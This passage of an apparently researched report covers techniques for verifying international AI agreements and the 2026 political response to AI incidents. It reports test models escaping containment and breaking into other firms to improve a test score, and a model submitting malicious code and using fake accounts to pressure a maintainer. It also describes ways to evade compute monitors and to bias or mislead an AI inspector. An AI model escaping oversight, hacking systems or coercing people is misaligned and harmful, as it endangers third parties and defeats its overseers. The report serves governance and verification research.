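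Shorter segments make a violation more likely to be caught. A violation lasting 1,000 minutes spans 1,000 one-minute segments or 100 ten-minute segments. The verifier re-runs the same amount of work on average in both cases, but its chance of catching the violation is 99.3% with one-minute segments and 39% with ten-minute segments. In training, however, the operator has to save a copy of the weights at the start of each segment, so shorter segments require more copies.

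Cankaya and colleagues use a similar formula for a fixed number of checks. If 0.1% of records are false, 3,200 random checks have about a 96% chance of finding at least one of them, regardless of how many records there are. This is reassuring only if the number of false records grows with the total. In a set of 100 million records, 0.1% is 100,000 false ones. If only 1,000 were false, the same 3,200 checks would have about a 3% chance of finding any.

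All of these figures assume that the records are complete and that the operator finalized them before learning which ones the verifier would choose. They also assume that re-running a violating segment always exposes it. If it did so only 90% of the time, the 99.3% would fall slightly, to 98.9%. False mismatches could cause more trouble. With a million honest segments, a 0.5% sample means about 5,000 re-runs, so a false mismatch rate of 0.1% would produce about five wrongful accusations.

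The calculation also does not apply to undeclared chips. Work on these chips leaves no record to sample, so a higher sampling rate would not help. A recomputation system therefore still depends on chip records, satellites and intelligence agencies to find them.

### Security features inside the chip

Many AI chips already have security features that could support verification. In attestation, the manufacturer places a secret key inside each chip. When the chip starts, it computes a hash of the software it is loading and signs the hash with the key. A verifier can then confirm that a genuine chip loaded that software. Another feature, confidential computing, encrypts data so that the machine's owner cannot read it while the chip is processing it.

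Attestation shows which software started, but it shows what that software did afterward only if the software keeps a trustworthy log. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) reports that even Nvidia's H100 has no built-in way to keep a sealed record of its use, and that someone with full control of the host computer can reset or forge its counters.

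Cloud customers use confidential computing to protect their data from the company that owns the machines. In an arms control agreement, the owner might be a government with unlimited physical access to the chips and a strong reason to cheat. Monfared and colleagues note that Nvidia excludes advanced physical attacks from the threats its system is meant to withstand, and that researchers have already broken it at low cost. China would also have to trust keys and designs from an American company. Cankaya and colleagues cite a survey of ways to check chips for hidden flaws, which found no single technique was enough against a highly capable adversary. Engineers cannot fix such flaws with a software update after the chip is made.

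Monfared and colleagues explored a method that does not require trust in the chip or its host computer. A verifier sends the chip a puzzle that takes a known amount of work and measures how long the answer takes. A late answer suggests that the chip is busy with something else. In their experiments, competing work changed the timing, but they call the measurements heuristic indicators, not proof. The puzzles also use electricity and computing time that the operator could have spent on useful work.

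Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, would enforce rules as well as check them. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse describe a secure processor that monitors the data going into and out of an AI chip and blocks forbidden work. It might stop a training run that passed a compute limit or continued before the developer had completed a required safety test. The processor would check compliance itself, so it would not have to report the chip's work to anyone. A protective enclosure would disable the chip if someone tried to open it.

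The parties could change a flexHEG's rules through software updates, but only if enough of them approved. That flexibility would help in an uncertain future, much as research on the MERS spike protein proved useful against COVID-19. But anyone who gained control of the updates could switch off or restrict another country's chips. Ammann, who helped develop the idea, considers it technically feasible and wants the design to be open so that every party can inspect it. Secure enclosures have protected other kinds of chip for more than 20 years, but *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* reports no working flexHEG.

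### Proving that a memory is empty

A hidden training run has to store its weights between steps. If the verifier could make an operator erase a chip's memory at unpredictable times, it could interrupt the run or greatly slow it. The difficulty is proving that the operator erased everything.

One solution is for the verifier to fill all of the memory with random data, then ask for the contents of randomly chosen locations. Random data cannot be compressed, so an operator who kept old data would have to leave out some of the new. An H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory. If the operator kept one gigabyte of old data, each request would have a 1 in 141 chance of hitting a missing part, and 1,000 requests would have about a 99.9% chance of exposing the gap.

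The answers have to arrive quickly, or the operator could fetch the missing data from another machine. Monfared and colleagues tested a related timing measurement, which shows whether data are in the chip's own memory or somewhere slower. The test must also cover every other place the operator could store a copy, such as hard drives and the host computer's memory.

Nvidia's chips can already overwrite their own memory, which protects one user's data from the next user. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), an analysis of Nvidia's confidential computing, found that a security processor does the overwriting and accepts only signed commands. But an outside verifier would still have to trust Nvidia's hardware and software. Amodo is working on memory wiping as a separate verification tool.

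### An AI inspector that forgets

Some questions require judgement. If an agreement forbade training a model to design weapons, re-running the training would only confirm what code and data the developer had used. Someone would still have to read them to judge whether the training broke the agreement, and few governments would let a rival's experts do so.

Scher and Thiergart suggest that two countries could jointly build an "evaluations bot" that both trust to run experiments on a secret model. Both sides would examine the bot and install it in a sealed facility with no outside connection. It would study the model, code or data and report a single answer to a question agreed on in advance. The two sides would then erase its memory and use the methods above to prove that nothing remained.

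A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information, so 1,000 answers could reveal no more than 125 bytes, about as much as a short sentence. This would protect secrets better than a human inspector, who cannot forget what they saw.

Trusting the answer is harder, because either country might secretly train the inspector to favour its own side, and nobody can reliably rule that out by examining a model's weights. The developer might also plant text or code to mislead the inspector. Because the system erases the evidence, the losing side could not easily check a disputed answer unless both sides had agreed to keep the material sealed for a second inspection. Other parts of the system, such as isolated computers and memory wiping, could be useful before anyone solves these problems.

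### The Amodo and Lucid prototypes

Two companies are trying to combine several tools into working systems. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a pilot that combines network taps with the matching method from *DiFR* on a rack of Nvidia H200s. The pilot should test whether the data recorded by a tap are complete enough for another computer to reproduce the work, which the individual studies could not test. Amodo is also developing power analysis and a way to hash network traffic. It says the pilot is under way but has not reported detection rates, false alarms or the effect on the rack's speed.

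Lucid Computing, a startup, focuses more on how the tools fail. Its *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a first version that adds verification equipment to two servers with eight H100s each and tests three claims, including one about where the computing takes place. A typical claim would be that a group of chips ran only inference during a certain period. A red team then tries to defeat the system while it handles real work.

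Lucid does not see the red team's plan in advance, and the host institute will publish the results even if the system fails. These rules address a weakness of the 2026 studies of power readings, in which the researchers who built each detector also chose the disguises used to test it. Lucid has not yet reported results. Sixteen chips are too few to reveal the problems of running the equipment across a large data centre, such as broken sensors, replacement parts and thousands of different jobs.

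The field around these projects is growing. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports that more than 100 researchers and engineers attended a May 2026 workshop on producing trustworthy evidence about AI systems. But in August, IFP was still recommending that the US create hardware testbeds and build a fully verifiable data centre.

### What a rival state would require

A rival government would have to consider attackers with far more money, time and access than a university laboratory. It would want its own engineers to take the device apart, and it would worry that the other side had built in a way to steal its secrets. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* judged in 2025 that operators could probably get around both on-chip and off-chip tools until research made substantial progress. The 2026 experiments are part of that progress, but a 99% detection rate against known disguises may not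 hold against an intelligence agency.

Physical access is another obstacle. Gargiulo and Kulp acknowledge that a regulator would need access to the monitored chips to install a current probe, and would probably need to stay on site continuously. The US and the Soviet Union argued for years over whether to allow three inspections a year or twenty. A permanent foreign presence inside the most valuable data centres would be a much bigger request.

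Using several tools together can reduce dependence on any one. If three independent checks each missed half of all violations, only one in eight would get past all three. But checks are seldom fully independent. Recomputation and Kimpson's monitor both start from the operator's declaration, and neither applies to a chip the verifier has not found. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* therefore adds whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence, which need little new technology.

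The closest model for the remaining work may be the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. Amodo cites it as an inspiration. In an AI version, American and Chinese engineers could install the same equipment in both countries, try to defeat it and compare results. The Amodo and Lucid projects could supply equipment for such a test, but neither project alone can show that both governments would accept the result.

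A treaty signed today to halt AI training would probably require data centres to shut down while inspectors and satellites checked that they stayed off, according to *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a summary by a self-described non-expert. Better verification tools would let the data centres switch back on for permitted work.

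## Expert estimates of which AI agreements could be checked, and when

Expert judgement is the main evidence on when governments could use a method to check a rival's compliance, since prototypes cannot show this. Most of that judgement is in four documents.

Harack and colleagues, 27 authors led from the University of Oxford, published their report in July 2025. They reviewed research in several fields and spoke informally with specialists. Not every author agrees with every claim. Mauricio Baker of the research organisation RAND and four co-authors wrote *Verifying International Agreements on AI* after reviewing the literature and interviewing 18 experts. Scher and Thiergart also consulted the literature and experts, but they describe their November 2024 time estimates as quick and preliminary, and have low confidence in most of them. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of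 Frontier AI* is a short brief that drew on an expert roundtable.

Harack, Baker and Scher all took part in that roundtable, as did Miles Brundage, who co-wrote both the Oxford report and the RAND paper, so the documents are not fully independent. Expert opinion still varies widely. The UN Scientific Advisory Board found that estimates for hardware that rival states could use to check each other ranged from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility".

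### Five families of agreement

Harack and colleagues wanted conclusions that would hold even if conditions turned out badly, so they made four pessimistic assumptions:

1. Developers can train a large model across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, so inspectors can't look only at the biggest sites.
2. Better algorithms may rapidly increase what a given amount of compute can do.
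3. Militaries and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work.
4. A treaty may have to regulate even that secret work in detail.

These assumptions make the report more credible when it judges that an agreement could be checked. Its negative judgments are less final, because an agreement that covered only civilian companies might be easier to check. But the report's forecasts for the next few years optimistically assume that major states will take verification seriously and pay for it.

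The report sorts possible agreements into five families and judges an example or two from each.

| Family | Example | If adopted in 2025 | After five years of serious effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer knowledge | Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Transfer resources | Share AI chips | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
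| Pool resources | Joint work towards an international goal | Yes | Yes |
| Prepare for emergencies | Detect dangerous computing and respond | No | Maybe |
| Regulate | Rules for computing in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate | Rules for AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

The political obstacle to sharing knowledge or chips is that the sender has to tolerate the risk of misuse. Pooling them in a joint institution is easier to check because members can see what the institution does with their contributions. European states accepted such an arrangement for vital industries in the European Coal and Steel Community.

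An agreement to pace frontier AI would mostly consist of rules for data centres, so the change from "no" to "yes" in that row matters most. That change depends on a neutral data centre where both sides can run checks on secret data without seeing it. Harack and colleagues admit that it is "not yet fully clear" that anyone can build one. Their "yes" is a forecast that engineers will solve this problem, and the pessimistic assumptions do not cover failure.

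Emergency detection would use much the same equipment, but if a group of states could shut down a dangerous AI system, a state might use the same mechanism to disable an enemy's systems in a war. If each state had a veto, the group might almost never act.

Agreements on weapons are even harder to check, because a military can install new software after the inspectors leave, and almost any detail of a weapon's design could help an enemy defeat it.

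### Secrets and missing evidence

Harack and colleagues break the trade-off between transparency and security into three parts: how sensitive the information is, how much a check reveals beyond what it needs to, and how much the other side's spies already know. Saddam Hussein kept obstructing United Nations weapons inspectors because he feared that foreign powers would use what they learned about his security apparatus to attack his regime. So a government can have reasons to block inspectors even when it has no banned weapons to hide. Baker and his co-authors suggest that a treaty could count refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself.

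The least intrusive AI inspections tend to reveal the least about compliance. An inspector walking through a data centre would see buildings, cables and machines, and probably few secrets. But without special tools, even someone in the same room as a computer can learn "essentially nothing" about its computations, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, which published the Oxford report. Reading the code and training data would reveal much more about compliance, but would also expose the information that companies and armies most want to protect.

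Governments can ease the trade-off by keeping AI chips away from military bases, so that inspectors have no reason to visit the bases. They can also agree to delay checks. The operator would hand over fingerprints of its data immediately and reveal the data itself months later, when it is less sensitive. But cheating would then take longer to detect, which makes it more attractive.

Proving that something did not happen is harder than proving that it did. A state can demonstrate an AI capability, but it cannot demonstrate that it has no secret team or hidden data centre. Verifiers usually start with what a state declares, then look for omissions and contradictions.

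Counting chips helps because the total is finite. Suppose a country has a million chips as fast as Nvidia's H100 and can account for 95% of them. At 40% of peak speed, the other 50,000 could perform 10²⁶ operations in about two months. If the country could account for 99.5%, the remaining 5,000 would need about 19 months. These figures depend on the estimate of the total, which would be too low if chips were produced secretly.

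### How much can inspectors learn from people?

Baker and his co-authors propose six layers of verification. Three use equipment: security features inside chips, network taps, and sensors such as power meters. The other three rely on people: whistleblower programmes, staff interviews, and national intelligence. Baker's team argues that each layer, if fully developed, could verify compliance on its own, at least for projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months. The layers that rely on people are currently the closest to ready.

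Harack and colleagues put less trust in personnel. They accept that interviews and whistleblower programmes are quick to set up, but don't think an agreement should depend on them, because a government could give secret work only to loyal staff and keep inspectors away from anyone else who knew about it. The disagreement probably reflects the cases each group had in mind. Harack and colleagues assume that a treaty may have to cover secret military work, for which a government could select loyal staff more easily than a large company could.

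A violation is more likely to be reported when more people know about it. If 500 people know and each independently has a 0.5% chance of reporting it within a year, the chance of at least one report is about 92%. With 50 people, it falls to 22%. These probabilities are only illustrative. Reporting by insiders will become a weaker check as AI systems take over more of the research, because a secret project will need fewer human accomplices.

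### Why the lead times differ

| Task | Who made the estimate | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Registers of chips, counts by inspectors | Scher and Thiergart | Under 1 year |
| Devices outside the chip | Harack and colleagues | Perhaps as little as several months |
| Sensors for power or network traffic | Scher and Thiergart | 1 to 3 years |
| Crash programme for a few key data centres | Harack and colleagues | About 1 year |
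| Stronger checks covering more chips | Harack and colleagues | 1 to 3 years |
| Secure processor added to existing chips | Scher and Thiergart | 1 to 3 years |
| New chips with stronger security | Scher and Thiergart | 2 to 5 years |

The estimates differ partly because they include different steps. A small team might design a simple device in months, but Scher and Thiergart say that making sensors for millions of chips could take a couple of years. New chips take longest because they must also replace enough of the old ones to matter. All the researchers therefore see advantages in equipment that engineers can add to existing data centres.

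The assumptions about political will matter even more. Scher and Thiergart assume a response like the US response to the September 11 attacks. They rate a mechanism as moderately feasible if fewer than 200 experts could probably work out the missing technology in a year. IFP estimated that the whole field had barely 50 people. They might need up to four years for one such mechanism. A crisis would bring in money and recruits, but the recruits would take time to become experts.

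The estimates also include little time for negotiation, since Scher and Thiergart's figures consist mostly of research and development time. Harack and colleagues note that the inspection protocol for START, the 1991 US-Soviet treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, was 500 pages long.

Events since July 2025 provide a weak test of the one-year estimate. That month, Harack and colleagues called a system for recording network traffic speculative because nobody had built one. By mid-2026, Cankaya and colleagues had published a detailed design, and Amodo was working on a pilot with one rack of chips. This is progress, but it is still far from covering a few key data centres. It does not refute the estimate, which assumed an intense effort by governments, but it does suggest that little can be expected within a year without such an effort.

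### What governments could do at once

Scher and Thiergart argue mainly that physical access can often replace missing technology. Secure chips that report their own location might take two to four years, but inspectors could count existing chips and install cameras in under a year. If no trusted computer existed for re-running a rival's work, inspectors could read the code instead.

Inspectors could also restrict the connections between chips. Chips exchange far more data when many of them train a model together than when they answer users' questions. A data centre could therefore divide its chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The groups could still write text for users but could not efficiently join a large training run. Inspectors would have to watch the equipment but would not need to see any code.

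*An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, makes the boldest version of this argument. It proposes "whole-lab inspection", in which American and Chinese inspectors would work inside the other country's leading AI companies, with read-only access to messages, work logs, code and records of chip use. They could question employees and use AI to search the logs. Such inspections could enforce rules that can't be checked by measuring power use, such as a ban on AI systems that conduct AI research on their own.

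The AI Frontiers commentary argues that losing secrecy would matter little because states can already steal AI companies' secrets. This is the weakest step in its argument, because inspectors would continuously get nearly all of the secrets, whereas spies get only some, late and at some risk. If the agreement collapsed, each country would keep what it had learned, and the one that had been behind would gain more. The commentary compares the plan to American and Russian inspectors counting nuclear warheads, but inspectors can count warheads without learning how to build them.

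Whole-lab inspection also covers only the laboratories that inspectors know about. AI Frontiers proposes finding the rest through chipmakers' sales records, satellite images and electricity use. But many existing chips have no known owner. Scher and Thiergart describe a state that spreads 100,000 chips over 20 sites. Each site would use about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes, which is too little for satellites to detect reliably. Even if spreading out the chips made training 30% more expensive, a government determined to cheat could afford it.

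Intelligence agencies might still find such sites through informers, intercepted messages or unusual purchases. They can start looking without a treaty, and until 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union checked their nuclear arms agreements without inspectors on each other's territory. But a government that publishes its evidence may expose the source, and if it keeps the evidence secret, other countries have to take its word.

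A complete shutdown is the easiest rule to check at known sites. Any running AI chip would break it, so inspectors would not need to know what the chip was computing, and satellites could look for heat from buildings that were supposed to be idle. But a shutdown would also end every service that ran on those chips. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), who drafted the treaty on superintelligence, want to preserve access to current AI applications. Verifiers would then have to tell permitted computing from forbidden computing, which is difficult.

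Some modest measures would be much easier politically. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) estimate that governments and companies could, in about a year, introduce checks on where exported chips are, who uses them and for what. They suggest the same methods could help monitor an international agreement. But the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, which first published the paper, warns that the US export-control agency has outdated technology and too little money even for its existing checks.

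With enough political will, governments could count chips, send inspectors and shut down data centres within months, so the claim that verification tools take years is too broad. It probably does take years to develop a way to check detailed rules while protecting each side's secrets and letting permitted work continue. Early investment would change leaders' decisions only if they would refuse the crude methods but accept the better ones.

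There is some reason to expect this, because fear of exposing secrets hardened opposition to inspections in both the test-ban talks and the talks on the biological weapons protocol. But Soviet resistance to inspections faded in the 1980s without a new instrument, so a change of leaders or a severe enough scare might make even intrusive inspections acceptable.

### Building tools that both countries trust

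Most of these estimates come from researchers in the US and Britain, but China would also have to accept the tools. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which the Safe AI Forum published on 24 November, has American, Chinese and other authors. It explains how broad goals could become specific claims that inspectors can check, and describes three complementary approaches, which rely on oversight, proof and infrastructure.

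Shih and colleagues consider joint research that both countries can trust more important than finishing a device quickly. They think some methods are more mature than others, and call for more research, testing and discussion with officials and companies. This could change the lead time, because if Chinese engineers will trust only equipment they have helped to design or test, an American prototype finished in two years may have to be followed by a second project. Working together from the beginning might be slower at first but avoid repeating the work later.

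Methods that protect secrets have attracted some interest in China. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, a commentary on a Tsinghua University website, Dong argues that cryptography can already prove that something happened without revealing a model's weights or data. This is true of simple records, such as a fingerprint showing that nobody has changed a file, but such proofs are still far too slow for the full calculations of a large language model. One commentary is also weak evidence of what the Chinese government would accept.

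The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that the US might regulate its own companies first and then try to extend the arrangement abroad. Companies generally have fewer resources for cheating than states, so weaker verification tools may be enough. Scher and Thiergart give the example of chips built mainly for inference. A major power could probably find a way to train models on them, but a company might struggle to do so without anyone reporting it. A tool that works against companies might still fail against a foreign intelligence service.

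### Does faster AI progress help?

AI can help engineers write software, design circuits and search for security flaws, but it can do less to speed up manufacturing, installation and negotiation. If a project takes T months and AI makes a fraction f of the work s times faster, the new lead time is

T × (1 − f + f/s).

If a verification system would take 36 months to build and AI made a third of that work ten times faster, the project would still take about 25 months. COVID-19 vaccine trials likewise took far longer than vaccine design.

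Faster AI progress also reduces the time available. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of capability by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take about 3,700 in three years, few enough to fit in one site that would be hard to find. If AI-driven research raised the improvement to tenfold a year, the number of chips would fall to 3,700 in about 17 months, and to about 800 by the time the 25-month project finished. In this example, AI shortens the engineering time by less than a third but the time available by more than half.

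The effect of better algorithms depends on what the agreement limits. Developers with the most chips benefit from them too, so a rule for the most capable models of the day could still focus on the largest data centres. A rule that banned a fixed level of capability would have to cover smaller and smaller data centres as algorithms improved.

More capable AI could also help a state break the verification system itself. Scher and Thiergart note that few organisations today can mount an attack with the equivalent of 1,000 skilled people working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. If AI systems matched human experts, attacks on that scale could become far more common. Defenders could use AI too, but they can't quickly replace security hardware in millions of chips. Scher and Thiergart think that trying to design protections against superintelligent systems now is probably futile.

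## What was ready when slowing AI reached heads of government in 2026

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government to help build AI governance tools, and by late September the presidents of the United States and China were discussing AI in person. The months from July to early December are the closest thing so far to a direct test of the case for building these tools early, although several decisions are still pending.

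### Before and after the July breach

Political positions on AI had begun to shift before the summer's best-known incident. On 7 April, Anthropic revealed that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos, could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. Axios reports that this prompted the Trump administration to act as a gatekeeper for new models. In May, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing that their governments would hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). On 4 June, Anthropic called for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier development. It added that a real pause would require companies in several countries to stop together, under rules everyone could verify (Philstar, 2026).

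On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped a closed environment and broken into at least two other companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The models were trying to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. Hugging Face had contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing, according to Nolan. That month, Anthropic also disclosed break-ins by its own models. Both companies paused some training, then largely resumed it after strengthening their safeguards, according to *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a report from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank.

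### A letter asking for tools

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, staff from several frontier companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that competition kept any one company or country from slowing down alone, and that society might need "the option to buy time" (quoted in Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates*). They asked only that the US government support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

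The letter had 1,134 signatures on 28 July, 267 of them anonymous, according to a copy of the public list that the GitHub user akrolsmir saved in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The signatories included 533 employees of Anthropic, 330 of OpenAI, 191 of Google and 62 of Meta. The total passed 1,200 the next day and had passed 1,300 by 4 August, according to the Office of Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026). Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, supported the letter and also called for mandatory rules. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed it, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

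The signatories could move within a week partly because the proposal already existed. Anthropic had published the central idea in June, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said OpenAI had helped shape the letter's wording. The letter did not specify any tools, which probably made it easier for employees of rival companies to sign. But an official who wanted to grant the request would first have had to work out what to build.

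### The September calls for a slowdown

On 4 September, a letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026) asked the companies to negotiate a joint pacing framework that third parties could verify. Its signatories expected AI to advance faster than governments could act. Four days later, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejected a pause, saying, "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

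The argument became much more public the following week, after a former Anthropic researcher's post about human extinction went viral. Altman and Amodei again urged the US to coordinate a slowdown with China, and Altman suggested Trump and Xi could win the Nobel Peace Prize for a deal. Both governments dismissed the idea on 14 September. Trump wrote that the only guardrail the country needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman called the American debate "fear-mongering". *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026), a Fortune article, also reports that people in China saw the calls as an attempt to protect the American lead.

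American voters were more receptive. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll from 17 to 20 September, 55% of respondents said slowing AI development would be good, and 73% worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm.

Trump and Xi met at the White House on 24 September. Beforehand, Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China took the same position, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). But at the summit, Xi urged safeguards that would keep AI under human control, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026).

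The next night, the White House announced that the US and China would set up a direct channel for reporting AI incidents and hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that neither government had explained which incidents would justify using the channel. Stan (2026) reported in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, wrote that the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

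On 29 September, 70 days after OpenAI's disclosure, Trump and the heads of leading technology companies signed a voluntary accord. The companies agreed to let independent auditors assess whether their AI systems work as intended, and to try to stop those systems from hacking into other systems. Trump compared the accord to a constitution and said he might create a ten-person board to police AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

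### From a task force to Shenzhen

On 4 October, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a federal task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, as the Washington Examiner reported.

In November, Amodei set out more detailed proposals in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Amodei wants legislation that would require frontier companies to assess risks, accept outside testing and admit evaluators to their offices. Under the proposals, the government could block risky training, and a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

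These proposals differ in the tools they need. Evaluators inside a company could see whether its staff were using a new model for research, so the US could enforce the waiting period at home without special hardware. Extending it to China would be much harder, because satellites and chip counts can't show which model a lab's researchers are using.

Bessent said on 10 November that the dialogue would let the United States and China exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, public statements still did not explain who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out.

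Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the US tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips. Trump told NBC that both leaders favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day, Trump promised not to allow strong regulation of AI.

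The most specific result concerned weapons. Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This broadened a 2024 understanding between Xi and President Biden that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. By late November, neither government had explained how the new commitment would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

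### What existed, and who used it

| Tool | State in the second half of 2026 | What decision-makers did |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls | In force for decades | Used them on American models and on chips |
| US-China trade talks | Already under way | Adapted them to include AI |
| CAISI | Federal office with staff | Gave it no announced role in the accord |
| UK AI Security Institute | Testing frontier models | Left it outside the US-China talks |
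| State laws | California's in force, New York's and Illinois's due in January 2027 | Passed them over, but included audits in the voluntary accord |
| Outside evaluators | Trained staff in existing organisations | Companies used them within weeks |
| Draft treaty | Full text available since November 2025 | Passed it over |
| Verification hardware | Small pilots | Passed it over |

The most forceful tool, export controls, had been built for another purpose. The Trump administration used them to take Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models off the market for several weeks. It also got OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and offer it in restricted tiers. The use of export controls resembles the Treasury's use of a 1934 currency fund to calm money markets in 2008, and it supports Chatham House's view that existing mechanisms tend to get used in crises.

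The improvised system also had drawbacks. In September, the Center for American Progress described it as secret licensing under the nominally voluntary framework that an executive order of 2 June had requested. The framework exempted Chinese open-weight models, so American companies faced more restrictions in the United States than their Chinese competitors did. Because the rules were secret, outsiders could not tell how far officials relied on CAISI's testing when they judged GPT-5.6.

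Existing diplomacy was useful too. The talks that prepared the September summit took place within trade consultations, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), and Bessent, the US finance minister, led the American side. Choosing the right delegates is also part of preparation. The think tank Brookings described a mismatch at an earlier US-China meeting on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, where the US sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign-policy officials.

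The UK AI Security Institute had the staff and access to find serious problems in AI models, but it still needed better containment for its own tests. In one of its July tests, Claude Mythos 5 had internet access and used it to submit malicious code to a real software project and create fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute published its account in October as *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* and says that no harm resulted.

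The state laws were only partly ready. California's SB 53 had been in force since January, but by IFP's reading it did not require OpenAI to disclose the July breach. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require large developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to the news site The Paypers. Illinois will require independent audits from January 2028. State attorneys general opened investigations into OpenAI over the breach before the New York and Illinois laws took effect. The September accord also relies on independent auditors, but its published terms do not connect this to the Illinois law, and the companies' promise is voluntary.

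Outside evaluation is the clearest case of a prepared tool that AI companies quickly put to use. On 15 October, 16 days after the accord, Anthropic announced that six staff from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had received access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions, according to *An update on independent evaluators*. OpenAI followed in mid-November with agreements covering METR and three other organisations, described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays in publication.

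These evaluators already had the skills and needed only permission to enter. Their quick arrival is good evidence for training people in advance. But each company chose its evaluators and negotiated the terms, so a rival government would have little reason to accept the evaluators' findings as proof that the company was complying with a treaty.

### The treaty nobody picked up

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, written by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), was the most complete draft agreement available. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Outside monitored sites, nobody could keep more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips provide. At 40% of peak speed, 16 H100s would take about 18 days to reach the lower threshold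 and about five years to reach the upper one. The chip limit would therefore make it hard to break the training ban at a small hidden site.

The upper threshold is far below the compute used to train current frontier models. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, used about four times the threshold. Adopting the treaty would therefore have meant halting frontier training at a time when neither president would accept a slowdown. Its drafters acknowledged in 2025 that the political will did not exist, and included a plan to introduce the treaty in stages.

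None of its limits appears in the announced results of the September or November summits. The 1963 test-ban negotiators, by contrast, had two drafts from the previous year and could choose the more modest one. A short text on reporting AI incidents might have been more useful in 2026 than a complete treaty, because the presidents were willing to sign something of that kind.

Verification hardware was even further from ready, since it existed only in small pilots. If governments had started the one-year crash programme that Harack and colleagues thought possible on the day the employees' letter appeared, it would have finished in July 2027, eight months after Shenzhen. None of the agreements announced from September to November funded such a programme.

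### A checklist for the next crisis

Organisations can also decide in advance what they will do when a crisis begins. An early 2026 memo for people in AI policy urged them to prepare for a "February 2020" moment, when AI would suddenly become the most important issue in politics, much as COVID-19 did. It advised each organisation to pick the one to three crises it thought most likely, list specific tasks for each, and update the lists twice a year. It then advised staff to work backwards to identify what they would wish they had already done, such as getting to know key officials' aides.

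When the author published the memo after the Hugging Face breach, they added that some people had found planning based on it very helpful in their response. This is very thin evidence, because the people are unnamed and the report comes second-hand from the person who gave the advice. The author also does not say what anyone did faster or better because of a checklist. They described the July response as smaller in scale than the crisis the memo was written for, so a checklist that helped then might still fail in a larger emergency.

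### What the sceptics expected

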